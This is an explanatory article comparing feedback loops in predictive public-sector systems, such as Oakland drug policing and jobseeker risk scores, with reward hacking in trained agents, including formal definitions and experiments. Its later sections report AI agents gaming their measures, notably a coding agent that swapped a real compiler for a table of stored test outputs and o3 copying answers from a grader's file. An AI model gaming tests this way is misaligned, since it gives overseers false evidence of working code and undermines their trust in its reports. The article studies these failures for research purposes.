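# Feedback loops in predictive public-sector systems compared with reward hacking in trained agents

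## What is being compared, and how

Public agencies use predictive models to decide where to send limited staff and money. A predictive model is a statistical rule, fitted to past records, that uses the known facts of a case to make a forecast, such as how likely a burglary is on a certain block tomorrow or how likely a benefit claim is to be fraudulent. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, list child welfare, benefit fraud and homelessness services among the fields where such forecasts regularly guide decisions. They also point out that developers mostly test these models for predictive accuracy, and that there is little accountability for whether people end up better off.

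Reinforcement learning is a different branch of AI. Engineers build an agent, which is a program that acts, for example in a game or through a robot arm. They let it try things and adjust it so that it becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more points.

Both kinds of system can fail while scoring well on their own metrics. A predictive model can change the records its owners later use to judge and retrain it, which creates a feedback loop. A trained agent can earn a high score while defeating the score's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. People writing about either failure tend to cite Goodhart's law, which says that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to trained agents. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) applies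 it to some predictive systems, but warns that predictions can change the world without anyone gaming a measure. Some researchers go further and directly liken the two failures. Whether they are right depends on how each failure works, so it helps to start with a simple example of each.

### A patrol that keeps going back

In a hypothetical city, the east and west sides have the same amount of drug dealing. For years the police have patrolled the east side more heavily, so their database holds more drug offences from there. A forecasting program fitted to that database ranks the east side as the likelier place for tomorrow's offences, and commanders send a patrol there. The officers see some dealing and record it in the database, while dealing on the west side goes unrecorded because no officer is there to see it. With the new entries, the next forecast ranks the east side ahead by a slightly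 wider margin.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac described this cycle in *To predict and serve?* (2016), a study of drug policing in Oakland, California. They wrote that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime". Other researchers have since derived the cycle mathematically by treating patrols as draws from an urn.

A predictive model learns from past cases, each of which pairs some facts with a recorded outcome, called the label. In the Oakland example, the label was a drug offence in the police database. Residents presumably care about drug crime itself, recorded or not, so the label is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use to train or judge a system in place of what they actually want. Recorded and actual drug crime can differ greatly. Lum and Isaac found about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of Oakland neighbourhoods than elsewhere in the city,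 while their estimates from a national health survey showed drug use spread fairly evenly. Those estimates apply national rates to one city and assume that people commit drug offences where they live, but only an enormous error could explain a gap that large.

The third term is retraining. Cities change, so agencies periodically refit their models on newer records. This is normally good practice, but it becomes a problem when the model's forecasts helped produce those records, because the model then learns partly from its own effects. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, define a feedback loop as predictions affecting the environment and so changing the input for later training. An agency can also be misled without retraining. If it checks forecasts against arrests, and officers make arrests mainly where the forecasts sent them, the model will look accurate regardless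 of where crime actually occurs.

A feedback loop can also make a forecast look wrong. Fybish and Susnjak's running example is a hospital model that flags patients who are likely to return soon after discharge. Staff give the flagged patients extra care, and fewer of them come back. A model retrained on those records will underestimate the risk for similar patients who get no extra care. The patrol forecast tends instead to lead to records that seem to confirm it, but in both cases the later records no longer show what would have happened without the model.

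### A boat that never finishes the race

In reinforcement learning, the reward is the number an agent receives for its actions. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gains reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which here means its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to increase the total reward over time. The method is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent how to do the task, but this also makes reward hacking possible.

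The standard illustration of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with racing well.

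In a boat-racing game, an agent stopped racing and circled in an isolated lagoon, where it repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The reward was a proxy for racing, so the training worked only in the narrow sense that it produced a policy with a high reward.

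Rewarding an agent only for finishing can work, but on a hard task an untrained agent may never succeed by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add points for useful steps along the way, called a shaping reward, and DeepMind (2020) explained the boat's targets this way. Dharna and colleagues describe the same difficulty in NetHack, a dungeon game whose real goal is to fetch an amulet and return to the surface. Agents reach that goal so rarely that rewarding it alone teaches them nothing. Researchers commonly use the game score instead, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon killing monsters.

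Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective or fails to serve it. Specification gaming is a wider term for satisfying the letter of a task but not its intent, though Dharna and colleagues treat the two as synonyms. Formal definitions also exist, for instance in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Reward hacking depends on the environment as well as the reward, so the same scoring rule can work on one course and fail on another. Dharna and colleagues remark that the boat agent would probably not have learned to circle on a course without a lagoon.

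### Four questions for every case

A patrol and a video game have little in common on the surface, so comparing them requires questions that make sense for both. "Score" here means a measure of the system's own performance, such as its accuracy or total reward, not the risk score that a model assigns to a person.

1. Does the proxy differ from the aim? The way to find out is to look for cases where one rises and the other does not. With the boat this was easy, since anyone watching could see that it never finished. In Oakland it took a health survey, which served as an outside measure: a record of the true outcome that the system's own decisions do not influence. Many public services have no such record.

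2. Does the system's output change the data that score it? A weather forecast leaves the weather alone. A navigation app is different: Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that if it sends enough drivers down the fastest road, the road jams and the forecast fails, although nobody tried to trick it. The boat is harder to classify. Every point it scores comes from its own conduct, yet the rule that turns hits into points stays the same throughout. So it matters what exactly has changed, the data or the rule.

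3. Does anything search for ways to raise the score, including through that change? To search, in this sense, is to try alternatives and keep what scores better. Reinforcement learning does this by construction. Training also adjusts a predictive model, but towards records that already exist, and it takes a closer look at each system to see whether anything favours a forecast for the sake of the records it will produce later. The searcher can also be a person. Loan applicants rearrange their finances to suit a bank's model, and Lum and Isaac raise the possibility that officers under pressure to be productive will look for extra arrests wherever the software sends them.

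4. Does stronger optimisation make the harm worse? Optimisation is whatever pushes the system to do better on its proxy, such as longer training or a more capable model. If the harm grows as the fit to the proxy improves, then better engineering of the same kind will not help. If a crude method does just as much harm, the cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in the records or in how the agency uses its staff.

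The length of a study can affect which system appears more biased. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with hot spots policing, an older approach that uses simple statistics to find the areas with the most crime. Both developed biased feedback loops. The predictive software was more accurate and, on average over the 300 days, less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it might have been the more biased of the two in a longer simulation.

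### Three grades of evidence

OpenAI's researchers could watch the boat. They had the game, the score and the agent's every move. Evidence on public agencies is rarely that good, and it comes in three grades:

- Measured in deployment: someone observed an agency using the system and recorded that its output changed the later data.
- Shown in simulation: someone ran a model on real or invented records, with an assumed rule for how the world responds to it.
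- Inferred from the design: someone knows where a tool's labels come from and reasons that a loop ought to follow.

The Oakland study belongs to the middle grade. Lum and Isaac ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of policing software, on Oakland's drug records for 2011. The algorithm was not in use there, and in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) Lum wrote of what would have happened "if this algorithm actually had been used". It mostly flagged places already over-represented in the police data. To study the loop, they assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra, simulated crimes back in. The forecasts then concentrated increasingly on the targeted places. This is good evidence that the loop follows if extra patrols raise recorded crime by a fifth, but not that they do raise it by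 that much, because nobody measured the effect in Oakland.

The distinction between simulated and observed feedback loops tends to get lost when later papers describe earlier ones. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) presented earlier work as showing that biased data leads to feedback loops when agencies use these algorithms "in real life". Their own study was also a simulation, in which loops appeared even with completely random crime data, a result they attributed to the choice of model. Semsar and colleagues doubt this explanation because the simulated police went only to the ten top-ranked areas, so the hot spots may have come from a shortage of officers rather than from the model.

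A study can use real data from police departments and still fall short of the top grade. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts that 38 American police agencies had received, and found that they fell disproportionately on areas where more Black and Latino people lived. This shows where the software directed patrols, but a feedback loop also requires that officers go there, that they record more crime as a result, and that the new records shape later forecasts. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. Extra patrols may not have produced extra arrests, which would count against a strong loop, or officers may have ignored the forecasts. The Markup could not tell which, because nearly every department refused to hand over records of how its officers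 had responded. Its warning that the software would reinforce old patterns if departments followed it is therefore an inference from the software's design.

Even a randomised trial can miss a feedback loop. In a Los Angeles trial, researchers compared days when an algorithm picked patrol areas with days when human analysts did, and found no significant racial difference in arrests. A loop would show up in where police were concentrated after long use of the algorithm, which, as Semsar and colleagues note, the trial did not examine.

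Field evidence is scarce for practical reasons. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that only a small part of the research on predictions that change their own data includes real-world experiments. Once an agency deploys a model, observers see only the changes that model caused, not those another model would have caused. People may take years to respond, and testing different models on the public can be expensive or unethical.

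The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) also had to use simulation to study predictive policing. It found that feedback loops "can easily occur in fully automated settings", according to *EU Fundamental Rights Agency report on AI algorithm biases*, a summary of its work. The condition of full automation matters because officers in a real force can read the forecast and patrol elsewhere.

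## How a prediction changes the data it is later judged on

Long before agencies retrained models, economists argued about whether anyone can forecast something that reacts to the forecast. Oskar Morgenstern held in 1928 that nobody could do this for the economy, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. If the outcome is a continuous function of the published forecast, and both range from 0 to 1, its graph is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. The curve must meet the diagonal, where outcome and forecast are equal, so at least one forecast will come true even after it is published.

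The argument does not show how to find that forecast or whether it is worth having. Machine-learning researchers took up both questions after *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) restated the problem in their field's terms. It defined a prediction as performative if it changes the distribution of the data it forecasts.

### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of data, meaning that different kinds of case keep turning up with the same frequencies. Training looks for the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that give the smallest average loss, where the loss is a penalty for prediction errors. Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed distribution with a distribution map, written D(θ). For each model an agency might deploy, the map gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that would follow. The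 performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one case, with its facts and outcome, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on it. Because θ affects both the loss and the distribution, there are two ways to lower the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting the present data better "learning" and shifting the data to make it easier to predict "steering".

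A performatively stable model has the smallest loss of any model on the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, since the new data gives no reason to change the model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data its own use would produce. An agency can check for stability by collecting new data and retraining, but to check for optimality it would have to know what data would have resulted from models it never used.

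Stable and optimal models can differ even in a simple case. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With illustrative numbers in their formula, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time if the forecast is 50 per cent, and each extra percentage point on the forecast adds a fifth of a point. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, because the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. But the forecast with the lowest squared error is about 83 per cent, although heads then come up only about 77 per cent of the time. Overstating the chance of heads reduces the error because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Ordinary retraining would not settle on 83 per cent, since it keeps correcting the forecast towards the latest results.

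### A forecast that doubles what it predicts

Suppose the average outcome is 10 + 0.5θ, where θ is now the forecast itself. For instance, 10 per cent of a group of jobseekers would still be out of work after a year without a forecast. Each percentage point in the forecast leads caseworkers to send training places elsewhere, which raises the share still out of work by half a point.

Suppose the outcome equals 10 plus half the forecast, and analysts retrain after each round so that the next forecast equals the last outcome. A first forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 10. A forecast of 10 then produces 15, 15 produces 17.5, and 17.5 produces 18.75, with the gap to 20 halving each time. At 20 the forecast stops changing, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The forecast is then accurate, but the outcome is twice the 10 that would occur without it.

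Measuring a forecast's accuracy cannot reveal this loop. The same data would come from a group in which 20 per cent stay out of work regardless of the forecast, or from one with a base rate of 5 per cent and a coefficient of 0.75. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved a general version of this in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If a single model with no randomness makes all the forecasts, people with the same features always receive the same forecast, so researchers generally cannot separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the features. Statistical tests for performativity therefore need something more, such as randomness in the forecasts. The outcome kept exceeding the forecast during the climb from 0 to 20, which hints at a loop, but a worsening job market could produce the same series.

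*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can always find forecasts that match average outcomes, even within many subgroups and even if people's response to the forecast has sudden jumps, but that these forecasts can explain none of the variation between people. For example, a forecast of 50 per cent might lead officials to treat people in a way that makes either outcome equally likely, while a firm forecast either way would have come true. Forecasting 50 per cent for everyone is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as forecast, but it does not help to tell one person from another. Someone who looked only at the data might conclude that the model had no influence on the outcomes.

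If the coefficient is 1 or more, the outcome never settles. At exactly 1, it rises by 10 every round. Above 1, the increases get larger each round, so with 10 + 1.5θ the outcomes are 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and the next would pass 100 per cent. Real quantities have limits, such as the hours a police force can work. A runaway loop in a public agency would probably stop at such a limit, where the forecast could look accurate again.

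### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three constants are:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model. Changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution of data by at most ε. The distance here is the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other, as if moving piles of earth.
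- β, the smoothness of the loss. Changing a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss, and so the push that training gives the parameters, by at most β.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, which is how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point. If γ is large, a given push moves the best parameters only a little.

A one-unit change in the model changes the data by up to ε, which changes the loss gradient by up to εβ, which in turn changes the next model by up to εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the model closer to the stable one. In the jobseeker example with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable model halves each round.

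The proof needs all of its assumptions. For example, Perdomo and colleagues give a case with a linear loss, where γ is zero, and retraining alternates between two extremes forever, however weakly the data respond. Under similar assumptions, they also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small, so retraining gets near the lowest achievable error.

Low error is a narrow aim, though. In the jobseeker example, if the random scatter around the average stays the same, a forecast of 20 is both stable and optimal, even though long-term unemployment has doubled at that forecast.

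### Five kinds of loop

The distribution map covers every way a model might change its data, but it doesn't describe any of them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision affects.

- A sampling loop changes who turns up for the next decision. If a public university admits few applicants from one group, others in that group may stop applying, and the university then has less data on them.
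- An individual loop changes the people or places themselves. Pagan and colleagues cite a model of inspectors who have more sites than they can visit. Incidents rise at the sites that nobody inspects and fall elsewhere in proportion to the inspections. This is an "adversarial" loop, because the sites are responding strategically.
- A feature loop changes the recorded facts that go into the model, but not the person. A benefits office could create one by counting earlier investigations as a risk factor, since each investigation would then raise the claimant's next score even if it found nothing.
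- An outcome loop changes the result that the model predicts. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe an employment service, modelled on an Austrian case, whose caseworkers use risk scores to allocate training. If they withhold the best courses from high-risk jobseekers, more of those jobseekers will stay unemployed, as predicted. In Swiss records, the same two researchers found that high-risk jobseekers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most.
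- A model loop changes which cases enter the training data. The patrol forecast is an example, since it helps to select the records for the next one.

Several of these loops can run at once, and they can be hard to tell apart. If applicants study for a university's entrance test, they may become better prepared (an individual loop) or only better at the test (a feature loop). Loops can also reduce errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommendation system whose initial data understated one group's interests, and a feature loop gradually corrected the error as users clicked.

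### Loops that change only the record

The arithmetic from the jobseeker example also applies to a police district. Residents report 10 drug offences a week, and patrols record one more for every two forecast. Recorded offences climb from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and settle at 20, just as unemployment did. The actual number of offences may have been 40 a week throughout, because this loop raises only the number recorded, whereas the jobseeker loop raised unemployment itself.

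The patrol data have selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only for the cases someone chose to act on. This problem is common in public decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases the defendant, and a clinic gets a diagnosis only for the patients it tests.

Researchers often call selective labels performative even though the outcome itself did not change. One reason is that an agency can apply the formal definition to whatever data it collects. If D(θ) stands for the agency's records, a new model changes D(θ) whether it changes people's behaviour or only which cases the agency examines. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) give another reason in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, from their work on bank fraud. When a bank blocks an application for an account, the account never exists, so the system has determined the outcome. The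 block prevents the fraud but does not change the applicant's intentions, which are what the bank wanted to predict.

Banks commonly label the applications they block as fraud and train the next model on them, which makes the problem worse. Pombal and colleagues simulated this practice on more than 500,000 real applications to a large bank, retraining the model each month. They set each model to wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest applicants. The models kept to that rate when measured against labels that counted blocked applications as fraud, but against the true labels, the error rate for older applicants rose from 8 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent in the last.

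*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) separates changes in the population from changes in whose outcomes the lender sees. It uses one distribution for the whole population and another for the people whose outcomes are seen. The paper proves that selective labels, where the lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, can ruin retraining even if the population doesn't change. In its example, every applicant would repay a loan, and the model's one adjustable number sets how strongly it favours a small group (a tenth of applicants). If the lender saw every outcome, the best setting would be zero. But a lender that starts with even a slight preference accepts only the small group, sees all of them repay, and so raises the preference to the highest value allowed.

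When a prediction has changed only the record, an outside measure can expose the error, as the health survey did for drug use in Oakland. But if the prediction has changed the outcome, even a perfect survey of the jobseekers would find 20 per cent of them out of work, as forecast. The original rate of 10 per cent would appear only among similar people whose caseworkers had no forecast to act on.

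Both effects can also occur together and change the data in opposite directions. Perdomo and colleagues mention that patrols sent because of a forecast may deter crime. If the officers also record more of the crime that remains, recorded crime can rise while actual crime falls.

### Warnings that prevent what they foretold

The jobseeker forecast was self-fulfilling because acting on it brought it closer to the truth. Fybish and Susnjak give a medical example in which a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Retraining the model on that death then reinforces its error.

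A self-defeating prediction leads people to prevent the predicted outcome, as with the hospital model that flags patients likely to return. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same effect in a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure, where prompt treatment can make the model seem to have overestimated the risk. Some American school districts likewise predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate, then give them extra help in the hope of proving the prediction wrong.

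Retraining can undo some of that benefit. Suppose that 30 per cent of a group of pupils would fail to graduate without help, and that each percentage point in the forecast brings enough help to cut the failure rate by half a point. A forecast of 30 per cent then leads to a failure rate of 15 per cent. If analysts treat the difference as an error and retrain, the forecast drops to 15, the school gives less help, and the failure rate rises to 22.5. With further retraining, both the forecast and the failure rate settle at 20, since 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. The forecast is now accurate, but 20 per cent of pupils fail, compared with 15 per cent under the original forecast. The jobseekers' forecast also ended at an accurate 20, after it had doubled the harm. If each point in the forecast brought enough help to cut the failure rate by a full point, retraining would make the forecast alternate between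 30 and 0 indefinitely.

Judging models by their accuracy in use can favour the harmful ones. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies models that keep their performance after deployment while making patients worse off. It also finds that a model getting worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones may be a sign that its use is helping.

Self-defeating predictions of low risk can also do harm. Zezulka and Genin discuss a pneumonia model, based on a study in Pittsburgh, that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. These patients had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, they would have sent such patients home, and more would have died. The deaths would at least have alerted someone to the problem, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast of high risk gives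 no such warning. Zezulka and Genin add that modellers could make the forecast accurate by assigning asthma patients a middling risk. Doctors would then give them middling care, with middling results, and the patients would still be worse off than before the model was used.

### What the theory takes for granted

In their 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues write that they know of nobody who has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Most experiments are simulations. In one, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data and assumed that borrowers change some of their financial details to get a better score.

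The basic theory also assumes that the world has finished reacting before each retraining, and that its reaction to a given model doesn't depend on what came before. Later versions allow for gradual reactions, and retraining can still converge under stricter conditions. But convergence takes many rounds, and Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it practical only where data are easy to get, as in a simulation. An employment service that retrained once a year would need five years to bring the jobseeker forecast within one point of 20.

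*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the convergence result to neural networks, but needs a stronger assumption about how the data respond to the model. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. A stable model may still be a poor one. Fybish and Susnjak, reviewing 84 works, report that retraining can end at different stable models depending on where it starts, that some stable models have the highest performative risk possible, and that repeated retraining can leave minority groups under-represented.

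The easiest case to study with real data is one where a forecast affects only the outcome of the person it concerns. School support fits this case if there is enough help for everyone. But in a district with a fixed budget, a high-risk forecast for one pupil may take help away from another, and the simpler theory no longer applies.

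## How a trained agent exploits a faulty reward

Retraining fits a forecasting model to whatever records have come in, whereas reinforcement learning searches for policies that earn more reward. If the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, this search can find ways to raise it that they never considered.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated motorway where an agent controlled a few cars joining from a slip road and a model of human driving controlled the rest. The researchers mainly wanted to keep commuting times short, but they rewarded the agent for the average speed of all the cars. This looks like a sensible proxy because faster traffic usually gets people home sooner.

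Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks scored better by stopping their cars on the slip road and never merging. The cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered the waiting ones and no longer had to slow down for them, so the average speed went up. But the average commute got longer because the people in the stopped cars were stuck. Average speed stopped being a good proxy for commute time once the agent created traffic the designers hadn't had in mind.

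### When two rewards can come apart

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. (The paper also appeared with "Gaming" in its title.) They start with two rewards, such as a true reward and a proxy, and a set of policies that an agent might follow. The two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

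J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁(π) is the total that policy π earns on average under the first reward, and J₂(π) is its average total under the second. The definition is met if some change of policy raises one total and lowers the other, whether or not training would make that change. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict test because nobody can reliably predict which policies an agent will pass through during training.

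The main example is a robot that cleans a house's attic, bedroom and kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1.

- If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is safe. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but no change that raises its score makes the house worse overall.
- If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, it is hackable. Cleaning the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

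A proxy can also include every room but get the values wrong. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 points and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, but the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner and the other two rooms together are worth 2.5.

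The safe cases depend on the robot following a fixed plan. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten scores 0.9 on average, and its work is worth 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, its score rises to 1 but the value of its work falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that something similar happens in every environment their theory covers. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy leads to it. We can therefore picture policies as points in a space and each reward as an even slope across it. From any point with room to move on all sides, some step goes up the proxy's slope and down the true reward's, unless the two slopes rise in the same direction or one of them is flat. So apart from a constant reward, which gives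 the agent no guidance, the only safe proxy is one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

If the robot must choose from a short list of permitted policies, such as its eight fixed cleaning plans, some useful proxies are safe even though they differ from the true reward. Looking only at policies that nearly maximise the proxy doesn't help, because they still fill a region of the space of policies.

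Under the theorem, reward hacking is possible in almost all cases, but not necessarily likely. The definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues admit that these policies matter less, since an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to happen to find a solution to climate change.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tried to estimate how often the harm occurs. They generated many small artificial environments, gave each a random true reward, and optimised a range of proxies with increasing force. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. Their proxies were random mixtures, so this figure may not apply to rewards that engineers design carefully.

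They explain the fall with the same picture of slopes. The possible policies fill a many-sided solid. At first, a step up the proxy's slope usually raises the true reward too, as long as the two slopes point less than a right angle apart. Eventually the policy reaches one of the solid's faces and can only move along it. The direction along that face that gains the most proxy reward may lower the true reward.

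### Doing worse than ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that Skalse and colleagues' test is too strict, since almost every proxy that people use would fail it. They wanted a definition that separates a reasonable proxy gone wrong from a reward that was bad from the start. For example, training an agent on the opposite of the true reward would produce terrible results, but nobody would call that reward a proxy.

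Their definition relies on a base policy, which is some existing way of doing the task, such as ordinary human driving. It has two conditions:

1. Under the base policy, the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated across the situations and actions that occur.
2. A policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. With R for the true reward, J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

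The slip road example meets both conditions. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, and the agent that blocks the slip road makes commutes much longer than human drivers would. The correlation did not prevent this because it came from human driving, and human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the agent close to the base policy during training.

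They tested the definition on the traffic task and four other simulated tasks. One agent set pandemic restrictions under a proxy that ignored their political downsides, and another dosed insulin under a proxy that put saving money ahead of the patient's health. A chatbot learned from a small model of human preferences, while a larger and more reliable model served as the true reward. A robot meant to water tomatoes got extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered. In every task the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it did harm. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

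| Simulated task | Base policy | Agent trained on the proxy | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

One weakness of this definition is that whether an agent counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. An agent that does slightly better than a poor base policy does not count as reward hacking, even if it would have done much better with a sound reward.

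Laidlaw and colleagues also cite Lum and Isaac's Oakland study as an example of real-world harm from reward hacking, but the study fits their own definition badly. The first condition is that the proxy worked before it was optimized. Recorded drug crime in Oakland may not meet it, because it was already a poor guide to drug use under the existing patrols. The second condition requires comparing results under the algorithm with those under the old patrols, but Oakland was not using the algorithm.

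### Harm that grows with capability

In 2022 reward hacking was well known from anecdotes, but few researchers had studied it systematically. The motorway was part of a larger experiment in which Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies for four settings: traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others used a different measure, such as speed instead of commuting time, or covered only part of the system, such as the road near the junction.

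The researchers then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger. Five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward. In four of those five, the fall came suddenly, when agents above a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the pandemic simulation, for example, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy did not include the political cost of restricting people so early.

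The sudden shifts make it hard to predict how a larger agent will behave by testing a small one. One of the four harmless proxies rewarded a plane in Riverraid for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents shot less, but they survived longer, passed more checkpoints and still scored more points.

Whether the true reward is lower also depends on whose aim counts as the true one. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true objective, taking the view of a patient with little money. Larger agents reduced the health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues later made health the true objective and cost the proxy.

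### Language models that cheat on tests

Most recent work on reward hacking concerns language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. Developers now give them tools for running code and editing files, and train them by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such checks are narrow. If the software checks only the final answer, a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning.

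In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. While working, the agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. A hidden set of tests checked the same features in combination. The written specification already required everything in the hidden tests, so a correct program would pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates.

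The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with project size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size was only a rough predictor.

The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. One agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later produced a version that did no compiling. The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected it because of its higher visible score. The switch from the first version to the second meets Skalse and colleagues' definition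 of reward hacking, since the visible score rose and the hidden score fell.

Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program, for example, passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. An honest but unskilled programmer could produce the same gap between visible and hidden scores, so the benchmark partly measures poor programming. This may be why weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, although Pan and colleagues had found more reward hacking in stronger agents.

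In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) looked for shortcuts by logging every command and file that an agent used. One task was to find certain records in a large log file, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 looked around the folder, found a file intended for the grader that held the answers, and copied them in two steps.

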